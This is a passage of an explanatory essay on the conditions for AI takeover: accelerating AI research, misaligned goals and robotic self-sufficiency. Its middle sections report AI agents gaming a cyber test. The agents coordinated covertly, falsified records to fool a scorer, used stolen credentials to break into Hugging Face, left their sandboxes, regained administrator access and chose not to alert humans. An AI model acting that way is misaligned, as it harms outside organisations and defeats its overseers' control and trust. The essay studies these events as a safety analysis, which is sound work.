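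METR's test can no longer measure the strongest models reliably. METR gives the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, the task length at which the model fails half the time, as "at least 16 hours" and regards anything above that as unreliable. Estimating the horizon requires enough tasks that the model fails, and few in METR's set are long enough, so one or two results can change the estimate a great deal. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive because someone skilled may have to spend days or weeks on each one to establish how long it takes.

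If the horizon did keep doubling every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year, from 16 hours to 128, or about three working weeks. But a company can't leave a model alone for three weeks if it succeeds only half the time. METR's tasks also have answers that a program can score, while much of research does not, since a researcher must decide which question to ask and when to give up on an idea.

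### The two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this part of the work. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and additional money for chips. It also had access to the web, but the papers' findings were not yet online. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

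The agents did all the engineering without human help, and the directions they proposed closely resembled those of the original researchers. But the reviewers rejected both papers without hesitation, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested promising ideas on small, hand-made datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

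The agents also handled criticism badly. The researchers had told them to seek reviews from other AI systems, and these reviews raised many of the problems that the researchers later found. In dozens of rounds, the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their papers and continuing with the same designs, when a good researcher would have started again.

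Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in nearly all the same ways. Both models have since been overtaken, and the group plans to test newer ones.

Other AI-written papers have passed peer review, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because acceptance depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the review were repeated. A developer can therefore submit many papers and announce only the one that is accepted.

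Anthropic got a more favourable result on judgement when it compared Claude's choices about AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Mythos Preview's choices were better 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Choosing well at one decision point is easier than running a project for a week, where an early mistake affects everything that follows. The results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that judgement is improving from a low level.

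### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop from public data. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. They traced the effects of a one-point gain around the loop.

1. The extra point makes research more productive by some percentage, which is the unknown.
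2. Efficiency then rises by about the same percentage, since efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year.
3. Each 1 percent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 of a point to the next model.

The loop sustains itself only if each point produces at least one more. To do that, each point must raise productivity by about 15 percent, because 15 × 0.065 is roughly 1.

The gain so far seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and made little clear difference to engineers' speed. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, so each point produces only about 0.6 of another. The paper concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they appear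 to be strengthening.

The fourfold figure comes from the staff's own estimates and is very likely too high, so the true return is very likely even lower than 9 percent. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, the recent return would be 19 percent, well above the threshold. The calculation is therefore good evidence that the loop was too weak over the whole period, but much poorer evidence of how strong it is now.

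Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI, according to the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report it published with the model in September. The company's safety policy treats such a doubling as a threshold, which is met if overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI could plausibly be the reason. By early November, Anthropic said in the filing it made before selling shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

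Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks AI has already sped up AI research dramatically. She bases this view, set out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), on a METR investigation of Anthropic published on 5 November. The investigators had unusually deep access to the company, but Cotra did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

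The question is still whether faster research would keep accelerating itself. AI tools could make research twice as fast and then stop getting better at it, in which case progress would continue at the doubled rate until the easy discoveries ran out. Still, the November news points to a larger effect than Anthropic had found in September, which makes the earlier figures less reassuring.

Even if AI progress does accelerate, it might be uneven. AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check, such as programming, mathematics and making its own training cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow abilities from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy, and show that the narrow ones could improve rapidly without the broad ones. This gap may reassure economists more than people concerned about subordination, because breaking into computer systems is a form of power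 and is largely programming. But persuading a parliament or commanding an army would depend on the broad abilities, which might improve much more slowly.

### How far apart the forecasts lie

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September, is the most prominent recent warning. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI. According to GovAI's summary, automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more. We would expect this danger from the cultural explanation of human power.

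*Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports an estimate that progress could become ten times as fast in about a year and a half if nothing held it back. A year's research would then take about five weeks. According to the article, an intelligence explosion does not appear to have begun, though the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point. Several things could hold it back: models still disobey instructions and cheat at tasks, data and computing power are scarce, and training a large model takes three months or more. Training time limits how quickly each generation of AI can help build the next, unless AI finds a way to shorten it too.

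In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) puts the chance at 60 percent or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved. He says he holds this view reluctantly. *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes a faster scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows by about the end of that year. Its writers meant it as one plausible course of events, and some of them thought a later date more likely.

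The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, and finds that they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later. In its 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming AGI does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

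Different definitions explain part of the gap between the forecasts. The institute's panel was forecasting AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas Clark's system only has to be good at building AI. But someone who expected Clark's system in 2028, and thought it would set off an intelligence explosion, would be unlikely to expect it to need another twenty years to master other occupations such as accountancy. People who forecast late dates must think either that full automation of AI research is further off or that the resulting feedback loop will be weak. In a smaller survey from August 2025, experts gave a 20 percent chance, and superforecasters an 8 percent chance, that the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029.

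The median expert has a poor recent forecasting record. The institute itself says that results on AI tests suggest the experts substantially underestimate progress. This is a reason to move towards the earlier dates. However, AI does best on tests, and people at the companies have their own reasons to believe that their work is about to change the world.

More data might not settle the disagreement. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a Georgetown University report on an expert workshop, found no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off, and warned that participants' different assumptions could lead them to interpret the same evidence differently. The results of an experiment inside a company would be harder to interpret in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial to measure how much extra model ability adds to researchers' productivity.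 Anthropic could, for example, give some teams a new model and leave others with the previous one, then compare how much research the teams completed. If the new model raised productivity by more than about 15 percent for each point on the index, and gains stayed that large as models improved, it would be much harder to argue that the loop was fading.

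## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

The second condition concerns whether AI systems pursue aims that people did not set. In the best-documented case so far, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets. The break-in took place over several days in July 2026, during a test. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for it or knew it was happening.

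### From a test to an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well a model can break into software. In each exercise, the agent has to use one specified weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. It had also tried to seal the agents off from the internet and from one another. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

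According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of the exercises. In some of them the named weakness cannot be used to break in, so agents that drew these exercises looked for other ways to pass. Agents had already done this in May, when some in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. On 27 June a security tool flagged odd activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. Heavy traffic from agents knocked the store offline on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it with a clean copy, which erased the notes, and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

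On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had been given an impossible exercise found a new way to leave messages in the store and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They also developed conventions. One agent created a personal mailbox, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, a second agent independently had the same idea, and it spread. Another agent, with a large computing budget left, took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and sent out hundreds of assignments.

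On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face login credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning it got the company's servers to return files that should have been protected, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. About 700 took part in all. They gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded private code and data. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, suddenly stopped running, and nobody has publicly explained why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

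Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alert about activity inside OpenAI's systems led its staff to the agents' files, where they found Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and announced its part in the attack a day later. It stopped the tests, and by 25 July it had ended all use of the experimental model. Wider pauses in training followed.

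### How METR looked for a motive

OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. The company gave them the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

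*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had little need to steal the answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and inferred that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the named weakness. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and some learned to falsify parts of the record of their actions. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier tests that would show how the scorer worked.

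OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated, and they did not need the attack even to cheat.

The investigators concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer, not by stealing answers. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's own report still describes the behaviour as a search for solutions. The investigators' figures partly explain the disagreement. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned the scorer as a reason, 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 66 mentioned shared infrastructure or credentials. When the investigators assigned each agent one main motive, about 60 percent wanted to understand the scorer or get at its code, and about 30 percent wanted solutions or transcripts.

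These percentages are rough, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did the sorting and the investigators did not have time to check its work carefully. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that reading the transcripts by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. An agent's written reasoning may also fail to reflect what drives its behaviour.

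OpenAI also limited the investigation. It agreed the list of questions with the investigators in advance and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not run the experimental model, which OpenAI had locked away. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their drafting decisions.

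Still, the agents' preoccupation with the scorer shows up in their messages and projects as well as in the sorted transcripts, so that part of the conclusion seems fairly secure. We know much less about whether they might have sought power. The agreed questions did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Reward-seeking

OpenAI attributes the attack in large part to reward hacking, in which a model trained by reward gets a high score without doing the task as intended. In one training exercise, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program broke into where it was stored and copied it. Training rewarded the copy, which made similar behaviour more likely. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the experimental model. The unsolved exercises made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of those that agents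 discussed on the board, which suggests that agents mostly turned to the board when honest work was failing.

The marking may have encouraged this. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, drawing on an October article in Fortune, describes an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. An agent that could not solve an exercise got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Suppose a pass scores 1, admitting failure scores 0, and cheating works once in 20 attempts. Cheating then scores 0.05 on average. If getting caught scored minus 0.1, that average would fall to minus 0.045, and admitting failure would score higher. But a penalty applies only to cheating that a grader detects, so it might also train agents to hide their cheating well.

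Anthropic has found some experimental support for this explanation. When it repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes, the model became more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one cyber exercise, the model attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

If this account is complete, the attack was far from a bid for control. The agent that handed out so many assignments was looking for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test. It seemed to stop pursuing this once other agents found no connection, though its run ended soon afterwards. An agent seeking power for its own sake would have had good reason to keep its access.

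Reward-seeking doesn't explain as well why some agents risked their own scores to help the others. Agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments that could wreck their own runs, because the results might help the rest. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated, then gave in to pressure from the others and wrote "Sacrifice rational." Many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag, so they may have felt they had little to lose. OpenAI thinks the habit of collaborating came from training in which agents worked together through an approved tool.

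Nobody at OpenAI had given these agents the goal of helping hundreds of other agents cheat on unrelated exercises, so the second condition held in this case, for a few days and over a fairly small matter. The evidence does not show that the agents had any lasting goal that required people to lose control.

### Harm without a wish to rule

Most of this account could be true without the agents being safe. About 700 agents attacked a company to pass a test, so agents with a larger task might do much more damage without wanting to rule. The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the investigators' report showed "exactly what has been predicted". Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on her blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six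 months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her percentage is a judgement, since there is no scale for measuring how close an incident comes to takeover.

The agents' attitude to authority is the best evidence for this view. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but continued. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part, and another held back from a step that could have damaged Hugging Face's servers. But Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only a handful that considered it. One agent thought of emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, but first asked the board for consent. A second agent vetoed the email as a form of manipulation, and the first obeyed. The outcome was good, but an agent made the decision without any person knowing.

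One reader of Cotra's post suggested that the systems were just trying very hard to finish their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information had become useful for that. This is another example of instrumental convergence, and it brings the two interpretations closer. Their supporters can agree about the agents' goals in July and still disagree about whether better tests and marking would be enough to prevent something worse.

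Researchers could help settle that by rebuilding the test in a sealed simulation, letting agents gain access to systems they should not enter, and then guaranteeing them a passing score. Agents that were only seeking reward should drop the access. If agents instead kept it, hid it from people or resisted shutdown, they would seem to value control for some other purpose. A second experiment could give agents ordinary, solvable tasks and let them admit failure without losing points. If they still banded together to take over other people's computers whenever this helped, fixing the tests would not be enough, even if none of them wanted power.

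METR wants investigators of future incidents to ask whether the agents would have gone further, and to trace the behaviour to particular training runs. METR expects a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has run a simpler test, measuring how often a model compromised other systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers. Behaviour that changes so much with instructions looks more like a habit than a fixed drive. But a hundredfold cut in 700 attackers would still leave seven, and this attack grew from the discoveries of a few agents.

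### Other break-ins in 2026

The Hugging Face attack was unusually large but not an isolated case. During training in June, an experimental OpenAI model had to find out how much public money the Australian state of Victoria spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that when the model could not find the figures, it broke into a Medicare statistics service and downloaded internal files and login details. OpenAI says that the model did not reach patients' records. The task had nothing to do with hacking, so such break-ins are not confined to tests of cyber ability.

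In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that an agent in another training run escaped its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, after the company had tightened its security. The complaint says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before anyone stepped in. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made 27 of these incidents public. The figure of 80 is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has yet tested the claims.

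The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Fortune's October article counted more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading laboratories left their test environments and attacked outside organisations. Other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. The attack on Hugging Face is still the most severe case OpenAI has found among its own models, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

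### What the agents lacked

The agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, and they used the outside systems they broke into mainly to store files and launch further attacks. They had no money of their own, only computing budgets set by OpenAI and access to other people's accounts. They also could not physically stop anyone from cutting the power. To keep what they had gained, they would have needed to copy the model to machines outside OpenAI's control and keep those machines running, which takes specialised chips and somebody to pay for them.

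They also could not survive being switched off. The attack faded after many of them stopped on 12 July, and OpenAI later encrypted the experimental model and restricted access to it. But on 19 July, agents running a different experimental model found material that the earlier ones had left in the software store, and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's staff then removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and started rebuilding the compromised systems.

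## Humanoid robots and factories that need no workers

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July, but they could not have replaced a failed fan in the servers they ran on. Butler's check still applies to AI systems because they depend on workers all along their supply chain, from data-centre electricians to chip-plant staff and copper miners. If enough of these workers stopped work, AI systems would stop too, some within days and the rest as their hardware failed. The third condition, physical independence, is met only once machines can do without all of them.

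AI systems could act in the physical world more easily than they could sustain themselves without human workers. A program that can steer a drone can already have physical effects, and factories make millions of drones a year. But a drone cannot rewire a substation, so an AI system that used drones to control people would still need those people to work. To sustain themselves, machines would have to do nearly every job from mining to chipmaking, including making more machines.

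### Robots in 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, has estimated how many robots of each kind the world made in 2025. The figures come from Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of output, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
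| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Robot arms do much of the serious work, mainly in car and electronics factories, but their production is growing slowest. Production of humanoids is growing fastest, but Denain and Rivière distrust that trend because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Most of today's models cannot do much useful work, which is why buyers want them for those purposes. Denain and Rivière do not give a percentage for "most".

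The trend has held so far in 2026. AgiBot, the largest Chinese maker, told the state newspaper Global Times that it shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of the year. Counterpoint Research puts that at 43.1 percent of the world market, which implies about 22,500 humanoids shipped worldwide in six months, more than in all of 2025. Doubling every six months would have given about 21,000. AgiBot also says it had made 20,000 humanoids in total by September. The shipment and production figures are the company's own, and they don't measure how many of the robots do work that a person would otherwise be paid to do.

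Tesla's experience shows how large that difference can be. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Tesla raised production of its Optimus humanoids from a few dozen a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Most stay inside Tesla for testing and data collection. Those in its factories do specific, programmed tasks in supervised areas.

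In October, Tesla announced that it had started production on a high-volume line in Fremont, California, and called the results its first production-quality robots. It has not published a unit count or a price, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Elon Musk, the chief executive, wants the line to make 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Musk told investors this would take at least a year. Before then, Tesla has to fix the robot's AI, mechanical design and reliability, including making sure it doesn't wear out after a month of use. Musk expects to deliver the first robots to outside customers around the end of 2027.

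### How fast factories could make them

If robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work, demand for them would be almost unlimited, since billions of people do such work, but the robots would still have to be built. Denain and Rivière ask how many the world could be making by the end of 2030 if robots reached that level at the end of 2027. They assume that ordinary managers and workers run the factories and that the new robots do not help build more robots.

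They first look at how industry has responded to sudden demand, mostly in wartime. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

The same wartime boost can be applied to humanoids. Denain and Rivière assume that by the end of 2027 the world will be making about 200,000 humanoids a year and growth in output will have slowed to one doubling every nine months. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, which the boost would raise to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. After three years at those rates, output would reach roughly 9 to 33 million a year, close to the 10 to 30 million that they give.

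Wartime production is an imperfect guide because a government at war can order car plants to make tanks. But a machine that could replace most manual labour might attract more money than any war has. So they also work out what would run short.

A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when funding is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an existing car plant can take under a year. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those plants would take about 40,000 people and running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000, a small workforce for an industry that could replace so many other workers.

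Most parts for humanoids are plentiful. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them. The exception is the reducer, a precision gear that sits between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six reducers of one kind, and manufacturers make about three million of those a year. Even if all of them went into humanoids, they would be enough for only 500,000 robots a year, which is about 30 times the 2025 output but half of Tesla's target for its Fremont factory alone.

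Tesla may partly avoid this limit by making its own parts. In a transcript published by AllMind AI, Musk says that Optimus, unlike a car, had no existing supply chain, so the company had to create one or do the work in-house. Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. But more capable hands would need more gears, and demand for reducers per robot could triple if the industry copied the complexity of Tesla's hands.

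Considering both factories and gears, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. All of these figures depend on robots becoming really useful by the end of 2027. Musk hopes to have solved the problem of Optimus wearing out by then.

### An economy that copies itself

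If robots could build robots, the number of human workers would no longer limit production. Robots already do this in a narrow sense. The Japanese company FANUC has long run a plant where robots assemble other robots, reportedly for weeks at a time with nobody on the factory floor. But people elsewhere make the castings, generate the electricity and repair the line when it breaks. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has calculated how fast an economy could grow if machines did all of that work too.

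Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. They show, for example, the value of the electricity that goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium, and of the aluminium that goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft. The American government compiles these tables from business surveys, and the newest detailed set covers about 400 industries in 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry uses. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was off by only a couple of percentage points.

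The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest growth such an economy can sustain if it reinvests all its output. A toy economy with two kinds of machine illustrates the idea.

- A steel machine makes 6 tonnes of steel a year.
- A building machine turns 12 tonnes of steel a year into 3 new machines of either kind.

Each building machine therefore needs two steel machines to supply it. If 200 machines make steel and 100 build, the economy produces 300 new machines in a year and doubles in size. Any other split gives slower growth. With 150 of each, there is only enough steel for 225 new machines. Von Neumann's method finds the best proportions and the resulting growth rate. Binder does the same for 400 industries instead of two, after allowing for wear.

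Now suppose that every machine needs an operator and that there are only 300 operators. Any extra machines would stand idle, so nobody would build them. Binder thinks real economies grow slowly for much the same reason. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because extra factories are no use without extra workers. If factories could make the workers too, this limit would disappear.

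He finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its physical output roughly every year. If people took half the output for themselves, it would double every 20 months. (In the toy economy, taking half the new machines leaves growth of 50 percent a year, which also gives a doubling time of about 20 months.)

His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026), adds the complications one at a time. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times, and each row includes everything in the rows above it.

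| What the calculation includes | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run day and night, with stops for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 16 | 12 |
| Delays in building and installing equipment | 18 | 14 |
| People consume about half the output | 36 | 26 |

Consumption makes by far the largest difference. The 20-month figure seems to leave out the delays and the more expensive energy, so his own numbers probably imply a doubling time of two to three years for an economy that still provides for people. That is still much faster than today's economies, which take decades to double. Data from 18 rich countries gives similar results for free labour. The average doubling time is 1.3 years without Britain and Ireland, whose figures Binder distrusts.

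Some of his assumptions make the estimate too slow. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that a mine without miners needs no canteen, driver's cab or payroll department. He also assumes no new inventions.

The calculation, however, describes an economy that already has the best proportions. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of American output today and would have to make up 17 percent. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models how long the transition would take. The automated sector reinvests everything it makes and also receives a fixed share of the existing economy's output each year. Suppose that share is 5 percent, the sector could double every year by itself, and it needs two dollars of equipment for each dollar of yearly output. It would then take almost five years to match the old economy. Raising the share to 10 percent would shorten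 this by only about a year, because most of the growth comes from the sector copying itself. The boom might therefore not look very dramatic in the national statistics for the first few years.

Binder's argument that investors would pay for all this depends on cheap robots. A $30,000 robot that replaces a worker on $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks if it runs nonstop. Musk says Tesla has to solve the problem of robots wearing out after a month. Even running nonstop, such a robot would save only about $21,600 in wages, less than it cost.

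### Three stages, and a worked example

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, reaches a similar doubling time but expects growth to speed up. In the first stage, which needs no new robots, AI systems direct human workers, perhaps through cameras and earpieces, and plan whole factories better than managers do. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this might raise physical output about tenfold, with workers becoming twice as productive, firms becoming three times as well organised, and the number of manual workers doubling as people lose office jobs.

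In the second stage, factories would run without workers. American manufacturing produces about half the value of its buildings and equipment each year, which suggests that equipment could reproduce itself in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to one year or less. After every one to five doublings in the number of robots, experience would make them cheap enough for the growth rate to double. In the third stage, tiny machines built with nanotechnology might copy themselves in days or weeks.

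The last stage rests on an analogy with living things such as fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days. They show that something with a brain can reproduce quickly, but nobody knows how to make machines of that size that could build power stations. The one-year estimate for the second stage is more solid. Binder's estimate agrees with it, but this is weaker support than it seems because Davidson and Hadshar credit him with suggesting the method. They also call their work a rough research note.

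If production doubled every year from 10 million robots a year, the top of Epoch's plausible range for 2030, it would pass a billion a year after about six years and eight months. With a doubling time of 20 months, the same hundredfold increase would take 11 years.

This assumes that robots can do every job in the supply chain and that supplies of gears, chips and electricity grow a hundredfold along with them. Binder estimates that a robot draws about a kilowatt, so a billion robots working at once would use a million megawatts, nearly a third of what the world's power stations now produce on average. Each year's new robots would need that much again, not counting the power for the computers running their AI. The example also assumes that somebody wants a billion robots a year and that nobody prevents their production.

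### Can robots learn to use their hands?

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews nine of the many objections that economists and technologists have raised to growth at this speed. The most immediate objection concerns hands.

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, argued in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that robot makers are collecting the wrong data. They train their machines largely on video of people at work, which does not record what those people's hands feel. Someone screwing a nut onto a bolt out of sight relies almost entirely on touch, and video can't show a robot how hard the person pressed. Language models could learn from a vast amount of existing text, but no comparable collection of touch data exists.

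Tesla's troubles support Brooks, at least for now. An Optimus engineer called the hand one of the hardest parts of the hardware. Musk told investors that fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but still survive constant wear, and that a robot's skin cannot heal. Tesla also lacks the kind of data for Optimus that its cars supply, so it plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. This partly answers Brooks, since a robot that practises can record forces as well as pictures. TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* reports that Figure, another American maker, has collected some 37.5 million videos of human activity through an app, an approach much closer to the one Brooks criticised.

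Binder replies that production needs less dexterity than people assume. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s, so machine bodies have long been good enough for skilled work if a competent mind controls them. Factory work also requires nimble fingers today only because engineers designed factories for people, whereas a robot with a drill built into its arm does not have to grip one.

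This reply is good for new factories but weaker for everything that already exists. An electrician tracing a fault behind a wall works in a space that nobody designed for robots, and the machines would depend on many such places until they had replaced them. The amputee using a hook also has a human brain and a lifetime's experience of handling things. Binder therefore shifts the problem from building a capable hand to building a mind that can control a simple one, and assumes that AI will solve it. Brooks's argument is a good reason to expect delay, but it doesn't show that robots can't learn touch.

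### The jobs left to people

Even very good robots might fail at a few jobs. The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of essential tasks, so the "weak links" limit total output. Amdahl's law, which already limits how fast Anthropic can add code, would then apply to the whole economy.

Binder accepts this but thinks the limit is a long way off. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone whose job had disappeared could move to those tasks, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. If production doubled every year, this would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

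That answers an economist's worry about growth, but the machines would still depend on people. If an economy grew 20-fold and still needed people for one task in 20, a strike by those people would stop everything. They would have to agree to strike, though, and the machines' owners might pay them very well not to. Rapid growth requires only that most essential human jobs disappear, while the third condition requires that all of them do, so an economy could double several times with Butler's check still in place.

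### Chips and energy

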